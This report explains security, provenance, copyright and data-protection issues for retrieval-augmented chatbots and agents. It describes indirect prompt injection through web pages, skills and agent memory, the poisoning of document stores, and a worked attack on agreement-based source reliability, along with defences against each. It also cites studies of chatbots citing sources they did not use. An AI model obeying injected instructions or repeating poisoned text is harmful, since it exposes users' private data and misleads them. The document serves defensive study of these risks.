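A digital signature can show who published a skill and whether anyone has changed the file since, but not whether the skill is safe, because a criminal can sign malware. It also doesn't cover instructions the skill downloads later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore advise developers to make skills self-contained and leave updates to the directory. Users would wait longer for fixes, and some skills that rely on live instructions would stop working.

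### Separating text from instructions

Developers can label retrieved text as information and train a model not to follow instructions in it. This reduces the risk from hidden instructions, but the model still processes the text together with the user's request, so a label can't guarantee that the model will ignore them.

A stricter design uses two models. One reads the web page but has no tools, and it can pass only a fixed type of answer, such as a price or a date, to a second model that has the tools but never sees the page. This keeps hidden instructions from reaching the second model, though a false price can still get through. The design suits simple lookups, but it doesn't work when the agent has to follow the instructions it reads, as it does with skills or when the user wants it to follow a setup guide on a web page.

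### Making memories expire

An expiry date limits how long a bad note can do harm. In the earlier example, deleting notes after seven days would cut the number of affected tasks from about 30 to seven. But the agent would also forget useful facts, such as a food allergy the user mentioned once. An operator could keep the user's own statements and delete notes based on web pages sooner, as long as the agent records where each note came from.

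Agents often rewrite or summarise old notes. If each new version starts a new expiry period, a false claim can survive indefinitely. The period has to run from the date the agent first read the claim.

### Limiting actions after an agent reads untrusted material

An operator can also restrict what an agent can do after it reads a web page or a stranger's message. The agent might have to ask the user before it sends an email, makes a payment, runs downloaded code or saves a permanent note. Of the controls discussed here, this one gives the most dependable protection against indirect prompt injection, because it doesn't depend on detecting the hidden instruction. The sources here do not measure how well it works in practice.

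The danger is greatest when an agent can read untrusted text, see private data and send messages to outsiders, a combination security researchers call the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of these abilities prevents a hidden instruction from making the agent send private data to an attacker, but many useful tasks need all three. An agent that answers customer emails, for example, has to read messages from strangers, look up their orders and send replies.

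Asking the user for approval keeps such tasks possible but takes time. An agent that handles 100 emails a day would ask 100 times, and a busy user would soon approve requests without reading them. The request also needs to show where its details came from. A user who sees only "Pay this invoice?" can't tell that the account number came from a web page the agent read a month ago.

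## What can provenance records establish, and what can they not?

Xu and colleagues want defences against poisoned text to rely more on provenance, because fluent false text often gets past content filters. But people often run together four claims about an item in a collection:

- who issued it
- whether anyone has changed it since
- how it reached the collection
- whether it is true.

Cryptography can provide good evidence for the first two claims, and an operator's logs can support the third. Neither can establish the fourth, because even a genuine letter from a bank can contain a mistake. Missing provenance doesn't prove that a document is wrong either, since an anonymous web page can be accurate.

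### Hashes, signatures and inventories

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, and changing a single comma in the file changes about half of them. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An operator who stores a file's hash can therefore recompute it later and detect any change, provided an intruder can't replace the stored hash as well. The hash doesn't show who wrote the file or whether its contents were already false when it arrived.

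A digital signature adds evidence about the issuer, who signs the file's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that somebody used the private key to sign exactly this file. To identify the issuer, they also need to know whose key it is, which they usually learn from a certificate provided by an organisation they trust.

A versioned inventory lists every item in a collection with its hash, source, version and date of admission, and keeps the earlier lists. Unlike signature checks on individual documents, it can reveal that a document has disappeared or that someone has restored an old version.

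For a large collection, the operator can hash every item, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash remains. Signing that last hash commits the operator to the whole collection. To prove that one item belonged to a collection of a million, the operator need only supply about 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. *TrustRAG* (2026), a blockchain proposal that shares its name with the filter described earlier, discusses a protocol of this kind and notes that the protocol treats trustworthiness as a matter of provenance.

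### Content credentials

Photographs and videos can carry a provenance record inside the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for these records, which it calls Content Credentials. A camera or editing program lists how it made or changed the picture, adds a hash of the picture, and signs the result. The signature usually identifies the device, program or company, not the photographer. The record can describe edits made before the picture reached a collection, but not how the picture got there.

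In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer showed that the camera could sign a picture it had not taken. Even a camera that works properly can sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a picture on a screen.

Many websites also remove the provenance record when they resize a picture, and a screenshot does not copy it, so a missing record is weak evidence of forgery. Starting in January 2027, a California law passed in 2025 will require large online platforms to stop knowingly removing this data where technically feasible.

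### A worked example

Suppose a shop's chatbot searches a collection of company policies. The head of customer service signs a document that gives customers 30 days to return goods, and the shop adds it to the inventory. The table shows four things that could happen next.

| Event | Valid signature? | Matches the current inventory? | Correct policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor changes "30" to "90" in the stored file | No | No | No |
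| A thief uses the manager's key and account to submit a new policy of 90 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone restores last year's signed policy of 14 days | Yes | No | No |
| The manager signs a real change to 45 days, but nobody registers it | Yes | No | Yes |

The system catches the contractor's change because the file no longer matches its hash, but it accepts the thief's document, which passes every check because the thief used an approved key and an approved route. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) notes that RAGShield, which checks provenance when documents enter a collection, was insufficient against an insider with a valid key.

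Requiring a second person to sign would make the stolen key harder to exploit, but would delay ordinary updates. The records are more useful once the shop discovers the theft. The shop can then cancel the key and use them to find every document the thief submitted with it. The search should use the admission dates in the shop's own log, because a thief can put a false date on a signed document.

The manager's unregistered change shows the opposite problem. A strict system rejects an accurate document because somebody forgot to register it, so the chatbot keeps telling customers that they have 30 days.

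### Provenance lost inside the system

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a provenance filter on a chatbot that answered questions about British building rules. Without a defence, five false passages per question made the chatbot give the attacker's value for 33 of 150 questions. A false value, such as a wrong width for an escape stair, would look as official as the correct one. In a separate test, the chatbot also repeated invented amendment notices in all 18 answers.

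The filter blocked text from any document that was not in an inventory of official files and their hashes. In the main configuration, it did not measurably reduce accuracy on questions without an attack, but in another configuration accuracy fell by 32 percentage points. The filter blocked false documents because they were missing from the inventory, without judging their content, so it would also block a genuine amendment that nobody had registered.

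He then left a genuine amendment out of the inventory to see how much accuracy would drop, and found no measurable loss because the filter had a gap. The system also builds a graph of facts from its documents, and the descriptions in that graph don't record which document they came from. The amendment's wording reached the language model through the graph in 14 of the 16 measurable cases, and poisoned text reached it the same way.

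Ordinary document stores can lose provenance in a similar way. A signature covers a whole document, but the retriever returns passages. Unless each passage keeps a link to its document, version and position, nobody can check it against the signed original. A passage can also be unaltered and correctly attributed but still misleading, because splitting the document can separate "Customers have 30 days" from the next sentence, "This does not apply to sale goods".

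He recommends checking and logging documents before the system indexes them, so that unapproved text never enters the graph. Answers should also give the edition and effective date of the rule they rely on.

### Expert votes before storage

*D-RAG* (Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts check documents before they enter a collection. Each subject, such as molecular biology, has its own database and group of approved members. A member proposes new information along with its sources, and the others compare the information with those sources. If at least 70% approve, the system stores the information and records hashes of it and its sources on a blockchain, a shared log that no single participant can rewrite.

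The record shows that enough members accepted the exact text of an item, but anyone using the item still relies on those members' judgement that it is true. To reduce bias, the system hides who proposed each item and how each member voted. As a result, if an item turns out to be false, nobody can look up what else the same member proposed.

Andersen and colleagues tested how well a language model ranked documents and how fast the system ran, but not whether experts would reject poisoned text. The cryptography for proposing and voting took less than 0.6 seconds with up to 100 members. Expert review would probably take longer. With 20 experts, at least 14 must approve each document. If each of them spends five minutes checking it, adding 200 documents a day would take more than 230 hours of expert time daily.

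### Weighting sources by reliability

An operator can also admit many sources but give some more weight during the search. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

where q is the question, d the document and s its type of source. They set λ by hand, at 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.50 for blogs and 0.35 for unknown sources.

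In a test with 120 health documents and ten questions, the share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. The share of poisoned documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two questions. The poisoned documents carried accurate labels such as "AI-generated", which made the test easier. An attacker who can label a document "peer-reviewed" avoids the penalty, so the operator has to assign the labels.

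Such weights can also rank honest small sources too low. A page from an unknown patient group that matches the question perfectly scores 0.35. A peer-reviewed article that barely addresses the question can score slightly higher, with a similarity of only 0.37.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate each source's reliability by comparing its answers with those of other sources. The system starts by giving every source a weight of 1. It then repeats two steps:

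1. For each test question, find the answer with the most weighted votes.
2. Calculate ŵ, the share of a source's answers that agree with the winners, and set its new weight to Nŵ − 1, where N is the number of sources.

One question was when the eighth season of a television series would return. Two sources gave November 2018, and one gave the correct date, November 2017. A simple majority vote would have selected 2018. The system chose 2017 because it had estimated the reliability of the correct source at 0.89 and that of the other two at 0.26 and 0.32.

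The method also worked fairly well on real people. It estimated that 17.5% of one politician's fact-checked claims were true, and the actual figure was 16.5%. For an account that posted breaking news, it estimated 66%, and the actual figure was 74%. Hwang and colleagues warn that specialised topics may have too few sources to compare, and that a reliable source can suddenly publish false information if someone hacks its account.

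Agreement between sources is a poor guide to their reliability when one attacker controls many of them. Suppose six of ten sources belong to an attacker and give the same false answer to each test question, while the other four answer correctly. The false answers win the first round by six votes to four. The attacker's sources then have a reliability of 1 and a weight of 10 × 1 − 1 = 9, while the honest sources have a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1, so the false answers also win every later round. The method still worked in experiments where as many as seven of nine sources were mostly false, but presumably those sources did not all give the same false answers.

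An attacker may not need a majority. A new website could copy accurate articles on 199 subjects and lie about one. If the test questions covered each subject once, the website's measured reliability would be 99.5%.

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system that adjusts a source's score according to whether users judge the answers correct. Lu, Tang and colleagues tested it on six sources they had created with different amounts of false text. When all six covered the same subjects, accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 37.4% to 46.6%, close to the 49.0% it reached with reliable sources. When the documents were divided among the sources, accuracy rose only from 34.4% to 37.4%. The system sometimes chose an irrelevant document from a trusted source over a relevant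 one from a lower-scoring source.

The blockchain makes secret changes to the scores difficult, but it can't show that users judged the answers correctly. Every new source also starts with the same score, so a publisher with a bad record could register again under another name. Preventing this requires checks on who may register. Kumar and Sahaym say that their own source-based method depends on an outside identity provider to stop people from creating false identities.

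Tests of poison detection can mislead when researchers assign the source labels themselves. In one study, those labels alone separated poisoned documents from honest ones perfectly, so the researchers did not count any result based on source trust as evidence that the method detects poison. A realistic test would include false documents from trusted sources and true ones from unknown sources.

### What a face gallery should record

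The same four claims apply to a photograph in a face gallery. An enrolment record should hold enough information to check why the photograph is there and whether it should stay. The table gives an invented example for a police watchlist.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Custody photograph, with the station, record number and hash | Checking that the gallery may use this source |
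| Dates | Taken in May 2019, added on 4 June 2026 | Judging how much the face may have aged |
| Legal basis and reason | Arrest warrant, with its number | Checking whether the warrant is still in force |
| Person responsible | Officer who approved the entry | Finding related entries after a mistake |
| Image quality | Face size, head angle and lighting | Rejecting pictures likely to cause false matches |
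| Review date | 4 July 2026 | Making someone confirm or delete the entry |

An entry in a facial recognition watchlist is accurate only if the photograph shows the named person and the reason for listing them is correct. The shop worker who wrongly accused Danielle Horan could have filled in every field correctly except the reason, so the record should also require evidence for the reason.

The provenance record has to stay attached to the photograph's template and to every copy. Otherwise, one police force may delete a photograph after an acquittal while another keeps searching its own copy. The operator also has to protect the record, because it may reveal an unproven accusation.

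Clearview's links to its source pages are useful evidence of where its pictures came from. But a link doesn't provide a legal basis for using a picture, and the page may not show when the picture was taken or who is in it.

### Do any rules require these records?

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on AI data security. It covers data used to operate AI systems as well as data used to train them. The agencies recommend tracking where data come from, checking hashes, signing revisions, and keeping a signed log that people can add to but not alter. The guidance is voluntary, but a customer could make it binding by contract.

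Britain's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, is also voluntary. It asks developers to document where they obtained public training data and when. This provision would not cover a document that a deployer later adds to a chatbot's collection.

The EU's AI Act requires documentation of where data in high-risk systems came from, but only for training, validation and testing data. It also requires logs for remote biometric identification that identify the reference database used in each search. Such a log can show which watchlist police searched without showing where its photographs came from.

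Data protection law comes closer to requiring an enrolment record. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to show that it holds personal data lawfully, keeps them accurate and doesn't keep them longer than necessary. The EU's separate rules for police require them, as far as possible, to distinguish suspects from victims and witnesses, and facts from personal assessments. Neither law prescribes a list of fields like the one above.

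## Who may use documents as a runtime source, and who may retrieve them?

A provenance record can show that a company's chatbot searches newspaper articles and a list of salaries, but not whether the newspapers agreed or which employees may see the salaries. The operator needs the right to put other people's material in the collection, and each user needs the right to retrieve it.

### Why retrieval raises different copyright questions from training

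A model no longer needs the articles it learned from once training is finished, but a retrieval system needs the text of its sources for every question. The system therefore either keeps copies or fetches the pages each time, and the model may repeat a passage in its answer.

The answer can also replace a visit to the source. A model trained last year has no information about this morning's news, but a chatbot that retrieves this morning's articles can give readers enough information that they skip the originals. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), written to advise the EU's Court of Justice before it rules, describes publishers' complaints that AI companies take articles from their websites without permission or payment, and that the resulting summaries reduce the publishers' revenue.

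### Like Company v Google

The opinion, delivered on 3 November 2026, concerns Like Company, a Hungarian firm that publishes free, ad-funded articles about Lake Balaton. The firm sued Google over answers that the Gemini chatbot gave in 2023 and 2024. Its claim relies on the EU's press publishers' right, which covers the online use of news articles and is separate from copyright.

Szpunar advised the Court to reject the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) that EU law generally allows training on protected works under an exception for text and data mining. Owners can opt out of that exception.

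For retrieval, his answer depends on how the chatbot obtained the article and how closely its reply follows it.

| What the chatbot does | Result under Szpunar's proposal |
|---|---|
| Reads a free article and reports its facts in new words | Allowed |
| Reads a free article and retells it so closely that the user no longer needs the original | Can infringe |
| Gets round a paywall and reports only the facts | Can infringe |

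Google argued that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly let chatbots reuse them. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar rejected this argument. Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible if infringing reuse is inherent in the provider's business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent such reuse.

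The example Like Company gave would probably fail the test. One of its articles reported that a singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a planned pool measuring 25 by 15 metres, 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. The article mentioned no such pool, and one with those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres. Invented details like these take a summary further from the article's wording and make infringement harder to prove, so a newspaper that objects to false summaries of its articles would need to rely on a different law.

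The proposal also does little to stop publishers from losing readers. An answer that reports only facts can replace a visit to the publisher's site as fully as a close retelling, because many people want only the facts. Szpunar accepts this because the right protects a publisher's investment in an article and does not give the publisher a monopoly on the news.

Schrepel (2026) criticises the opinion's economics in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them unsourced. The central one is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, which no competition authority has found. The European Copyright Society had earlier urged the Court to be cautious, partly because the Hungarian court had left the facts unclear.

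The judges began deliberating in November and don't have to follow the opinion. Szpunar gave a similar opinion on 19 November in a case about Belgian law, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). In his view, an online service that reuses an article the publisher has already put online needs the publisher's permission. A country can make such services negotiate and hand over the information needed to work out a payment, but it can't force either side to sign a contract.

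### The American cases

More than a dozen publishers, including Condé Nast, Forbes and the Guardian, sued the AI company Cohere in New York in February 2025. They objected both to Cohere training on their articles and to its chatbot retrieving the articles and summarising or copying them. In November 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the claim that close summaries infringe copyright even when they don't repeat whole passages.

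The publishers of the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024. They alleged that Perplexity copied their articles into an index for its answer engine and invited users to "skip the links". The court refused to dismiss or move the case in August 2025, and the New York Times filed its own suit against Perplexity that December.

These early rulings let the cases continue without deciding whether retrieval is fair use, the American defence for some unlicensed copying. Courts weighing that defence consider the effect on the market for the original, so evidence that people read AI answers instead of visiting the source could matter more in New York than under Szpunar's test.

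### Separate signals for training and retrieval

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. The rules are traditionally written for crawlers by name, so an owner who objects to one use of the pages has to know which company's crawler collects them for that use, and has to update the file whenever a new crawler appears.

In September 2025, the internet company Cloudflare introduced signals that let website owners specify how their content may be used. An owner can write "search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no" to allow ordinary search results but refuse AI training and retrieval for AI answers. Cloudflare added signals allowing search and refusing training to the files it managed for 3.8 million sites. It left "ai-input" unset because it did not know what those owners wanted.

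The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a common vocabulary for almost two years. Cooper reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the IETF working group has nearly settled a definition of "AI training" and provisionally agreed on most of a definition of "search". Participants still disagree about runtime use, including whether to call it "AI use", "inference" or "grounding" (using retrieved pages to support an answer).

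On 30 October 2026 four companies backed a shared signal for training alone. An Anthropic engineer drafted it, and it has no official status at the IETF. In the draft's example, a site that refuses training except on its press pages writes:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The rule with the longest matching path applies. A page under /press-kit/ matches both rules, but the second has the longer path, so the owner permits training on that page. A page under /news/ matches only the first.

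The companies will treat runtime use differently. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) gives their plans, and *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes Microsoft's extra options.

| Company | Start of the shared training signal | How a site refuses runtime use |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | The same signal also removes the site from Gemini answers that cite web pages |
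| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | A separate control, which leaves the site in Bing's search results |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Rules for its individual crawlers |
| Anthropic | No date, but work has begun | Rules for its individual crawlers |

A publisher that wants Gemini to cite its work but not train on it can't use the shared signal to tell Google this. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) says the signal does not help against grounding, which is true of the draft but not of Google's plan.

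Refusing runtime use also has a downside for the public. If reliable newspapers opt out and propaganda sites don't, there will be more subjects on which chatbots find false pages and few reliable ones.

### Do crawlers comply?

A robots.txt file does not block access to documents. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the new training opt-out signal a voluntary effort, and Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, points out that publishers depend on companies to honour it. Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to follow such preferences, but the code is also voluntary.

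Cloudflare tested compliance with robots.txt in 2025 by setting up new websites that no search engine had indexed and that disallowed all crawlers. When it asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity still described their contents. Cloudflare accused the company of using undeclared crawlers that looked like an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had attributed another firm's traffic to it, and that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is not crawling.

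That second argument matters beyond Perplexity. An assistant that opens one page at a user's request resembles a browser, and browsers do not check robots.txt. But a million users who each ask one question can produce as many requests as a crawler, and the publisher loses the same visits.

TollBit reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells publishers tools for charging AI companies, and its customers may not be typical of the web. Owners who need to keep bots out reliably are better off with a login, a paywall or a technical block. Under Szpunar's proposal, this would also strengthen their legal position, because bypassing an effective barrier can infringe even when the answer contains only facts.

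### How a shared index exposes private files

A system may be allowed to store documents that some of its users aren't allowed to see. Suppose a company connects its chatbot to all its shared drives. An indexing program with an administrator's access adds passages from every file to the collection, but nobody copies the files' access rules to those passages. An intern who can't open the payroll file then asks the chatbot what the finance director earns. The payroll file is the closest match, so the retriever passes it to the language model, which tells the intern the salary.

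Instructing the model to keep salaries secret is a weak safeguard, because the model has already received the figure and an intern can try rephrasing the question. The system has to withhold the passage containing the figure from the model.

Whether a system checks permissions before or after searching affects how many passages a user receives. Suppose an intern may read 10% of the company's passages, access is unrelated to subject, and the system retrieves ten passages per question. If the system searches first and then removes forbidden passages, one will remain on average, and none will remain in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of searches. If it first limits the search to passages the intern may read, it can return ten every time. Filtering first takes more engineering because many fast indexes work best when they search everything.

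Permissions also change. If an employee moves from payroll to sales on Monday and the index updates its copy of the access rules every Sunday, the chatbot will keep showing them salaries for six days. Checking the original system's rules at each search prevents this but adds a delay. Saved answers have to be checked too. If the chatbot reuses a reply it gave the finance director when the intern asks the same question, no search takes place, so a check on the retriever never runs.

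Even a perfect permission check enforces only the permissions that have been set, which may be wrong. Many companies have sensitive files that someone shared with all staff by mistake. Few people would have come across such a file in an old folder, but a chatbot can find it in seconds. An operator should therefore look for files with overly wide access before connecting them to the chatbot.

The Datenschutzkonferenz recommends limiting each role to certain parts of both the embedding database and the original documents, and keeping departments' data separate. If an employee uses the system for several purposes, their role should match the current task. For example, someone who processes sick leave and also plans training courses should not be able to retrieve medical notes while planning a course.

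### What survives a deletion

Deleting a file from a shared drive may leave its passages and embeddings in the index, its text in backups, and quotations from it in saved answers and chat logs. Some databases first mark an entry as deleted and remove it later. An agent may also have summarised the file in its notes without naming it, in which case a search for the file's name won't find the summary.

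An embedding is a list of numbers, but it can reveal the text it was computed from. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) repeatedly guessed a text, computed the guess's embedding and corrected the guess. They recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly 25 words) exactly. Longer passages are harder to recover, and the attacker needs access to the same embedding model. Still, an operator who deletes passages but keeps their embeddings has not reliably deleted the information.

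The Datenschutzkonferenz is fairly optimistic that ordinary retention periods can apply to both the documents and the embedding database, because staff can locate individual entries in each. That requires a link from each document to everything the system derived from it, and these links are much easier to record when the document arrives than to reconstruct years later.

### The German authorities' guidance

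The guidance is the fullest official treatment of RAG under the GDPR. It assumes a favourable case, in which one organisation runs the whole system on its own computers and the model only puts facts from the documents into words. A company that rents the model or the database from a cloud provider also has to work out who is responsible for what.

| Principle | What RAG makes easier | What remains difficult |
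|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Staff can correct or replace a faulty document | The model may prefer what it learned in training when a document contradicts it |
| Transparency | The system can show which passages it gave the model | Nobody can fully explain the embeddings or how the model reached its answer |
| Confidentiality | The operator can restrict documents by role | Attackers may poison the collection or work out whether it contains a particular record |
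| Purpose | The operator can separate documents by task | The model may combine a document with personal data from its training |
| Storage limits | Staff can delete a record when its retention period ends | Personal data may remain in the model's weights |
| Individuals' rights | People can usually see, correct and erase data in documents, embeddings, prompts and answers | Nobody has largely solved this for the weights |

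Some of the advice on accuracy is to strip out page numbers and footers before splitting documents, keep each passage to a complete thought, and use an embedding model trained on German if the documents are in German. Operators should also remove or anonymise personal data that the system doesn't need.

The concern about purpose is that a model may combine a retrieved file with personal data it learned in training. Suppose a personnel file names an employee, and the model learned from old news reports that somebody of that name once went bankrupt. The bankruptcy could affect the model's assessment of the employee without appearing in the answer. The operator usually doesn't know what personal data the weights contain, so a reviewer might never notice. The authorities want operators to look for effective safeguards at the design stage, but do not name one that would solve this problem. They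 also ask whether computing embeddings from a file still serves the purpose for which the organisation collected it.

The authorities are strictest about outside sources. An operator must check that it may lawfully use such a source and that the data are suitable and accurate, and the authorities think web search usually fails this test. The guidance isn't binding law, and a court might disagree. But if applied as written, it would make web search hard to justify for many questions about named people, even where copyright law allows the chatbot to repeat the facts it finds.

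RAG doesn't make an unlawfully trained model lawful either. The Datenschutzkonferenz (2025) accepts that retrieval can be part of the response to such a model, depending on the design. For example, an operator could use a smaller model that has memorised fewer people's data and run it without sending files to an outside provider. Where the law requires weighing the operator's interests against those of the people concerned, such measures can count in the operator's favour, but only if they go beyond what the law already requires. A company therefore still has to ask how a model was trained, even if its chatbot is meant to answer only from the company's own files.

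## What must be disclosed about a reference collection, and to whom?

An operator can record which gallery a system searched or which passages it gave a language model. The law seldom requires the operator to show those records to outsiders, and its requirements depend on whether the person asking is a member of the public, a regulator, a user or someone a result has harmed.

### What the public can find out

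Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, such as the model behind a chatbot, must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The summary must follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which requires the company to list, among other things, the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped.

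The company can leave out data that the model retrieves while it runs. The Commission reasons that the act mentions only "training", so data used through RAG belong in the mandatory sections only if the model actively learns from them. In a footnote, the Commission accepts that retrieved data may significantly influence the output and may matter to people who want to exercise their rights, so it lets companies disclose the data voluntarily.

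Suppose a developer trains a model on a newspaper's old articles, and the chatbot's search tool also fetches new ones each morning. The newspaper may appear in the training data summary because of the old articles. If the developer doesn't train its next model on them but keeps fetching new ones, the newspaper can disappear from the next summary while still losing readers to the chatbot.

Making the RAG section mandatory would only partly help. The company that supplies the model writes the summary, and it usually can't see the files its customers connect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that keeps training its model must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. But a document store can change daily. A mandatory section would work best for a developer's own web search, because the developer knows which sites the search reads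 most.

Even the training summaries have been slow to appear. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026, and none from the major providers. The Commission could not fine anyone for missing summaries until 2 August 2026. Fines can now reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

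### What regulators can see

The AI Act gives regulators more information, but mainly about high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants and remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, usually without their involvement. A shop's refund chatbot would not normally be high-risk, so the duties below would not apply to its document store.

The articles of the act that matter most here are Article 10 on data, Article 12 on logs, Article 13 on instructions, Article 15 on security and Article 26 on deployers.

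| Article | Main duty | What it means for a reference collection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Providers check the origin, suitability and possible bias of training, validation and testing data | Covers a gallery used for testing, but not the one a customer searches |
| 12(3) | Remote biometric identification systems log the reference database they searched | Identifies the database, but not necessarily its version or contents |
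| 13 | Providers tell deployers how accurate the system is and what may affect its accuracy | Should cover the effect of gallery size |
| 15 | Systems resist outsiders who try to alter their output | Mentions poisoned training data, but not poisoned document stores |
| 26 | Deployers use suitable input data and keep logs for at least six months | Depends partly on whether the collection counts as input data |

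Article 10 covers only training, validation and testing data. The Commission's website makes it look broader, because a non-binding summary above the text says that the requirements apply to all data sets used in high-risk systems.

The logs have gaps too. If police rebuild a watchlist every morning, the watchlist's name in the log won't show who was on it on a given day. Article 12 also requires the log to keep a probe only when the search led to a match. This protects passers-by, but it means nobody can use the log to count the people the system should have recognised but missed.

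Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that describe known circumstances that may affect accuracy. Gallery size is surely one such circumstance, because a larger gallery produces more false matches. But the article doesn't require deployers to tell anyone what they have put in the gallery.

The general duty in Article 15 probably covers poisoned document stores, even though its list of attacks doesn't name them. The list includes inputs designed to make a model err, which could describe a poisoned passage. The article is harder to apply to a dishonest employee, because it refers to "unauthorised third parties" and the employee may be allowed to edit the documents.

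Police must record each face search of stored footage in the case file, show the record to regulators on request and send them annual reports. They can leave out sensitive operational data and combine several deployments in one report. To search for a particular suspect, they must also ask a judge, or an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review, for authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation when they first identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The search that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit was of this exempt kind, since police had a picture but no name.

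### Is a document store "input data"?

Article 26 requires deployers to make sure that input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative. The act defines input data as data that a system receives or directly acquires and uses to produce an output. A retrieved passage fits this definition well, and the Commission's template describes data used through RAG as "other input data".

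Article 12 suggests the opposite, at least for faces. It separates the input data from the reference database the system checks them against, so the face being checked is input and the stored faces are not. One way to reconcile the two is to treat a passage as input once the system gives it to the model, and the rest of the store as a reference database. No court appears to have ruled on this, and the template cannot settle it because only courts can interpret the act authoritatively.

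Whether all documents in a store count as input data may matter less than it seems, because even if they do, the deployer only has to ensure that they are relevant and representative. A forged building rule that gives the wrong width for an escape stair is still highly relevant to a question about escape stairs. The provision does not mention accuracy, permission to use a document or who added it. When an agent searches the open web, the deployer controls little beyond which sites it searches.

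### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national systems for checking compliance. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, including biometric identification and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, puts these delays at 16 and 12 months respectively. The ban on building face galleries by untargeted scraping already applies.

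Systems already in use have longer to comply. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, under which the duties apply to an older high-risk system only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a shop's older system has no such deadline. Adding a million faces to a gallery probably isn't a design change, even though it may affect the error rate more than a new algorithm would.

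### Do chatbots cite the sources they used?

Users of an ordinary chatbot have no general right under the AI Act to know its sources. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's list of its main duties includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and labelling deepfakes, but not naming the documents behind an answer. When Article 26 takes effect, an employer that uses a high-risk system to assess job applicants will have to tell them so, but will not have to disclose which records the system consulted.

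Many chatbots cite sources, but often incorrectly. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center tested eight AI search tools for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025). They gave each tool extracts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Google returned the original article in its first three results for every extract. The AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

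The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested more typical questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the other three assistants. Both tests used services from the first half of 2025, so current versions may do better.

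A cited page can also support an answer that the model did not take from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were of this kind. The model seemed to answer from what it already knew and then cite a document that agreed. A user who checks such a citation will find that it supports the answer but won't learn why the model gave it.

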